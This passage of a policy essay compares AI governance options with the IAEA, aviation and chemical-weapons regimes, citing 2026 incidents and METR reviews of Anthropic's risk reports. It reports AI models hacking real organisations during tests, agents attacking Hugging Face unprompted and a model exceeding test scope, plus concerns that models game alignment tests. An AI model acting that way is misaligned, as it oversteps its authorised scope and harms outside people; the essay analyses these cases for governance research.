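Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the brief treats corporate misconduct as a technical mystery and sidelines legal liability. Without liability, companies have less reason to prevent damage, but if every report can become evidence in court, their lawyers will limit what the reports say. The American aviation system protects a pilot who reports a near miss, but does not extend that protection to accidents. On that model, OpenAI could have reported the sighting in May without penalty and still have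 been liable for the damage in July.

The panel said that people had overlooked ordinary security, so it was less lenient than the objection implies. But it made no recommendations and left governments to choose among practices from aviation, nuclear power and other fields.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that two of the three had not noticed. The models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

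Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the security company Irregular, its testing partner, had left the connection open. The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic said it found no evidence of lasting harm, and it suspended all cybersecurity tests that might reach the internet.

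The search had missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found the missing transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent, and Claude reviewed those. The second search found the same four break-ins and no others as serious.

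Counting chips would have failed here, as it would have at OpenAI, because the hardware was in place and the company had ordered the tests. An agency could not have relied on complaints from the victims either, since at least two of them did not know anything had happened.

Two parts of the safety function worked, although both were voluntary. One company's public report prompted another to search its files, and preparing for an outside review exposed an incident that the first search had missed. Nuclear plants also correct faults before reviewers arrive, so some of the benefit of a peer review may come before the visit. If Anthropic had found the January break-in at the time and shared the details, OpenAI might have checked its own test environment before the summer.

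A routine check, in which someone outside the test team tried to reach the internet from inside the supposedly closed network, might have prevented all four break-ins, since all four tests came from the same partner and had the same kind of fault. It would not have corrected the models' behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to a failure of operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A site review could address the first problem, but the other two require tests of the models and changes in training.

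Assistance might have helped the victims. Security training could help an organisation with weak passwords protect itself, including against human attackers. But Anthropic did not name the organisations, so it is impossible to say whether they are the kind an international programme would reach.

A fifth case shows that safety testing can itself be risky. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during testing, as was its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report on 4 August and has since changed the practice. AI testers may have to run the dangerous system, whereas nuclear reviewers read documents and watch staff. An international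 agency that did such AI testing would therefore need outside scrutiny itself.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese consent matters most, because the two countries have most of the world's computing power for AI. Their main written agreement on AI dates from Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. The commitments are nearly the same in both texts, though the American one calls the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", and the Chinese one calls it AI.

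| Function | Consent it needs | What the September texts provide |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | A specific promise, a declaration and standing access for inspectors | None of these |
| Safety: reviews | An invitation for each visit and a standard to review against | Neither, although the dialogue could discuss both |
| Safety: incident warnings | A duty to warn and a definition of an incident | A channel, with no stated duty or definition |
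| Assistance | A supplier's offer and a recipient's promise | Neither |

The two countries had made a more specific commitment in November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is closer to a promise a state could break, but neither government declared anything for the other to check or let anyone inspect its command systems. Compliance would be very hard to verify without revealing military secrets.

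China and the US were probably able to agree on a communication channel because it requires little of either. Neither has to admit foreign visitors, and each decides what to pass on. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, so they may see the channel partly as a way to prevent misunderstandings during a confrontation. That would be valuable if one country mistook a runaway agent from the other for a deliberate attack.

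But the published commitments include no duty to warn like the one in the Early Notification Convention. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a company in Shanghai instead of Hugging Face, Washington could have used the channel to tell Beijing the attack was an accident, or stayed silent. For the first week, OpenAI did not know what had happened.

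## The case for one agency with several functions

Governments put inspection, safety advice and assistance together in the IAEA, and Article XII of its Statute lists safety measures among the safeguards. The three tradeoffs are reasons to keep these functions apart, but a designer who knows the difference between them can still have good reasons for wanting one agency for AI.

### Inspection as the price of help

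The oldest reason is political:

1. No world authority can make a government admit inspectors, so each government has to agree.
2. A government agrees only if it expects something in return.
3. Most governments have no leading AI company and no rival's laboratory to watch. They lack chips, computing time and trained people.

An agency that offered only inspections would give these countries little reason to join or pay dues. Their membership would matter because a company could avoid inspectors by building its next data centre in a country outside the agreement. The IAEA's founders faced much the same problem, and Eisenhower's plan began with a bank of uranium for peaceful use.

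But separate bodies can handle the two halves of the bargain. An American company sold South Korea its first power reactor, and the IAEA's inspectors counted the fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty linked the two by making delivery depend on safeguards. Similarly, a development bank could pay for a regional computing centre on condition that a separate inspectorate had access to it. The bank would need to know only whether the country had let the inspectors in, and could do without their findings.

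Separate bodies make it easier for suppliers to waive the condition, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did for India in 2008. A joint agency could withhold its own help, but it might not. For example, the IAEA's Board let Syria's power station study go ahead while the agency was investigating Syria.

Governments do want something in return for accepting inspections, but the most powerful countries may want the right to inspect their rivals rather than assistance, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in their 1987 missile treaty.

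### When a careless developer endangers other countries

The next argument, which also supports OpenAI's 2023 proposal, starts from a difference between reactors and AI:

1. Governments need international inspections mainly to find out what other countries might do to them.
2. A reactor accident does most of its harm in and around the country that licensed the reactor. Governments therefore left safety to national regulators, and made only the checks for bombs compulsory.
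3. A badly controlled AI system can harm people anywhere, even if its government and its developer intended no harm.

If so, an agency that could demand a chip count but only advise on safety would have its powers the wrong way round.

The events of 2026 support giving one agency several functions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had told them to, and a chip inventory would have shown nothing wrong at any point. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the attack, thinks that the world will probably need shared technical standards for preventing loss of control, and that someone will have to enforce them internationally.

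But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, also explains why inspectors could not yet do the job. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but training may only have taught the model to pass them. Cotra considers the companies' current claims too general and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly.

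Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of what an inspector would have to work with. One part uses eight main claims to argue that the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is low. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. If they do, the company thinks its precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

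Readers can put very different numbers on those words. One reader might take them to mean a 1 per cent chance of hidden misalignment and an 80 per cent chance that the precautions work. The chance that the misalignment exists and the precautions fail is then 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2 per cent. Another reader might take them to mean 5 per cent and 60 per cent, which gives 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 per cent, ten times the first figure. Both readings fit the report's wording. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, or their abilities may change suddenly as they grow.

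METR gave its verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's training or precautions would stop them. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If the next model were much more capable, an inspector could not clear it on the same grounds.

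Jurkovic and colleagues also described their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government with only the public version might have been more reassured than METR's reviewers were.

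With better access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data about AI systems that do AI research. This helped, but some uncertainty remained. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a treaty had attached a duty to that threshold, it would have been uncertain whether the duty applied.

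Some of the most useful evidence also comes too late for an inspector who has to clear a model before release. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the evidence in Anthropic's own report inadequate. METR relied partly on its own tests and partly on the fact that, since the model's release, no one had publicly reported that it had automated any key field. The problem may be growing. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

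Governments could still make parts of the safety function compulsory. An inspector can establish whether a company admitted reviewers, kept its logs, and had an outsider try to reach the internet from its closed test network last month. Those questions have yes-or-no answers, whereas competent reviewers may disagree about whether the model itself is safe. The argument therefore makes a good case for standing consent to safety reviews, but a much weaker one for letting an agency declare a country in breach because reviewers were not convinced that a model was safe.

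### One team of experts

A single agency should be cheaper than three and better at each job. Few people can judge whether an advanced AI system is dangerous, and three agencies would have to compete with one another, as well as with the companies, to hire them. The agencies would need much of the same knowledge. Both reading chip logs for signs of a forbidden training run and advising on safe training require an understanding of how training works. Advisory visits would also help with inspections, because an inspector who has advised twenty laboratories knows what a normal one looks like and is harder to deceive.

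METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This shows the benefit of having one organisation examine several companies, since METR could compare competitors that would not have given one another access.

But the same access gives the visitors valuable secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

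If the same experts next advised a government building its own models, they would still remember which research methods had worked at Anthropic, even if they locked away its documents. A company that expected this would show them less. An agency could assign separate staff to each job, seal the files, and make people wait before moving between departments. Stricter separation would reduce the savings from having a single agency, though the departments could still share training courses, laboratories and software.

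The functions also need different publication rules. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that companies can copy one another's precautions and outside scientists can judge the evaluators. That suits safety work, but chip inspectors would have to keep most of what they saw confidential, or companies and governments would resist letting them in.

Advisers may also grow too close to the people they advise. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Gyges was responding to a promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. A treaty could stop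 a company from withdrawing access, but it could not stop advisers from becoming friends with their hosts. Friendship may help an adviser hear about problems, but it makes reporting a violation awkward.

### Small and vague beginnings

The remaining argument supports calls for an "IAEA for AI" that don't specify what the agency would do. If negotiators specify strict powers at the start, each government can see what it would lose, and some will leave the negotiations. A broad purpose lets governments with different aims sign the same text. Once the agency exists, its staff gain experience, governments get used to them, and stronger powers become easier to accept.

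The IAEA's history fits this argument well. States that joined in 1957 did not have to accept inspections. The model agreement for comprehensive safeguards came in 1972, and the Additional Protocol in 1997. According to Röhrlich, the founders found the future of nuclear energy as uncertain as policymakers now find that of AI, and several prominent figures of the time doubted that the spread of the bomb could be stopped at all. If the founders had waited until they knew what inspectors would need, there might have been no agency to strengthen. In Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of expert studies, Julia Morse likewise suggests that a small AI agreement could expand rapidly.

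The IAEA did start small, but its Statute clearly defined its functions, listing seven powers and specifying in Article XII what inspectors could see. The Statute left open which states would accept inspections, and states settled that later in agreements with precise terms of their own. A call for an "IAEA for AI" that doesn't specify whether the agency should have inspectors or advisers gives negotiators much less to build on.

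Slow growth is also riskier for a technology that changes quickly. The IAEA's Statute came into force three years and seven months after Eisenhower's speech. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a computing limit that took as long to come into force would by then allow models that needed more than 50 times as much computing when the limit was proposed.

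The pace may have increased since then. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, the factor would be more than 2,500.

RSIS, a school of international affairs in Singapore, argued in 2023 that AI regulation need not take the decades of back and forth that nuclear regulation did. The Early Notification Convention is a precedent for speed, since governments adopted it five months after the Chernobyl accident and it entered into force a month later. But it was quick partly because it had one narrow task, which is an argument for starting with something small and precisely defined.

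### Critics who reject the nuclear comparison

Some critics reject the IAEA as a model entirely, but they are mostly thinking of its safeguards. Several of them recommend something close to its safety work instead.

In their Chatham House article, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis conclude that the IAEA's verification methods would not work for AI because AI is intangible. That objection is stronger for models than for chips, and it does not affect safety standards or assistance, since neither depends on tracing a material.

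Afina and Lewis also wrote in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. The break-ins of 2026 show that models under test can harm outsiders without anyone intending it. This does not prove that AI could cause a catastrophe, but it is enough to justify common safety rules, whatever one thinks about the risk of human extinction.

The two critics do want an international agency, and everything they propose is research or safety work. They suggest as models the UN climate panel or the International Telecommunication Union, which sets standards and revises its radio regulations at conferences held every three or four years. An AI agency would need a faster procedure. For the release of AI products, they prefer something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged launches and strict audits.

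Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and that the nuclear record suggests states act together only after they agree on the threat. This counts against any function that needs standing consent, including compulsory safety reviews. States that disagree about the threat could still exchange test methods, invite reviewers or pay for training.

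Stewart's lesson fits the Non-Proliferation Treaty better than the founding of the IAEA. Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. When the negotiations began, the United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing about the new agency's purpose. They could create it without fully agreeing on the danger, but states needed more agreement before they accepted comprehensive inspections.

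According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Stewart stresses in the same article that private companies dominate AI. That makes national law essential, because a government can promise access to a company's data centre only if it can require the company to provide it. But private ownership does not rule out safeguards or safety reviews, since both already take place at privately owned nuclear plants.

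*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere, and the article argues that AI has no such ingredient. A few firms dominate the supply of advanced chips today, but smugglers get around export controls and Chinese companies may catch up. This weakens both chip-based safeguards and any bargain that offers chips in return for restraint. It is less of a problem for an agreement that includes China, because the main alternative supplier would be a party to it.

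The article also argues that a single nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes useful by degrees. That makes any limit on AI look arbitrary, but it also means inspectors could tolerate more error, because a country that slightly exceeded the limit would gain little. The article accepts that superintelligence might be an exception, where small violations could matter a great deal. It recommends bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a better model. ICAO sets safety standards, which the IAEA also does.

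### Brundage's agency and its limits

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, likes the idea of an "IAEA for AI" and thinks that chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. One company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one other company, ASML. The agency he describes would check that chips were not going missing and that nobody was carrying model weights out of a data centre. It would also audit AI systems against safety and security standards.

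Brundage doubts whether such an agency would be enough. *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* observes that few people disputed the IAEA's main findings about Iran, yet bombs still fell. Once inspectors have established the facts, governments still have to decide what to do about a country that breaks the rules. That limit applies most directly to safeguards, but offering assistance as well would give an agency little leverage over a government determined to build a forbidden system.

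Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors may be able to follow the ten largest data centres but not the thousand largest. They may also not notice that a company has switched off an important safety feature because it was slowing research. Missing this is as much a problem for safety reviews as for safeguards.

AI inspectors could have even less time to respond than nuclear inspectors. Breakout time is the period between deciding to build a bomb and having one, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep it at about a year. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for some dangerous changes to an AI system might conceivably be hours or seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows. If so, an annual inspection would be useless for catching the change, and even a permanent team might be too slow. He suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might help, but their developers would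 have to show that these models can be trusted, which is the problem METR found in Anthropic's report.

He is too generous to the IAEA in one respect. He credits it with helping to keep nuclear power safe and says there has been no accident comparable to Chernobyl since. Fukushima received the same top rating on the international scale, although it released much less radiation.

### One roof or separate bodies

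A designer who wants to join functions openly can put them in separate departments of one organisation or in separate bodies linked by treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) takes the first approach. Its inspectors verify that members have no chemical weapons, while another division helps members protect themselves against chemical attack and use chemistry peacefully. Members accept both parts when they join.

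This gives the organisation its own penalties, but they are not strong. After it found Syria in violation in 2021, its members suspended Syria's privileges, but Russia's support for Syria in the UN Security Council blocked anything stricter (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*). Its inspectors can also demand entry at 12 hours' notice for a challenge inspection, but only if a member requests one.

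Civil aviation relies more on links between separate authorities. In their chapter of Microsoft's collection, David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz explain how ICAO sets standards. Technical experts draft a standard, and two-thirds of the council must approve it. It then takes effect unless a majority of member states object within three months. ICAO cannot enforce its standards. National regulators license airlines and aircraft, and each country decided for itself whether to ground the Boeing 737 MAX.

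The Chicago Convention of 1944 links these authorities by requiring members to recognise one another's certificates if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. A country may tell ICAO that it will depart from a standard, but other countries may then turn its airlines away. This puts pressure on governments to comply, even though ICAO has no inspectors who can punish them.

An AI agreement could copy aviation's approach by letting certified models into members' markets. This would work less well for AI, because an aircraft needs permission to land in a country, whereas an agent can attack a foreign company over the internet without permission. Market access would also be a weak incentive for secret or military projects.

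| | Departments in one organisation | Separate bodies linked by treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Joining | One decision covers every function | A country can join some bodies and not others |
| Secrets | Need strict barriers between departments | Stay apart unless the treaty requires sharing |
| Breaking a rule | The organisation can withdraw its own help or voting rights | Other bodies have to act on the finding |
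| Main weakness | A dispute over one function can disrupt the rest | Governments can waive or ignore the links |

For AI, separate bodies seem better for chip inspections and safety reviews. Inspections need firm findings and confidential records, while safety reviews depend on frank conversations and findings that others can learn from. Existing development banks could provide assistance and require access for inspectors when the help includes large numbers of chips. The case for one organisation is stronger if few countries would join an inspectorate on its own, or if there are too few experts to staff several bodies.

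Separate agreements also limit the damage from a dispute. When North Korea left the IAEA in 1994, its safeguards agreement stayed in force because it was based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country that left an AI inspectorate could likewise remain bound by a separate agreement to warn others about a runaway system.
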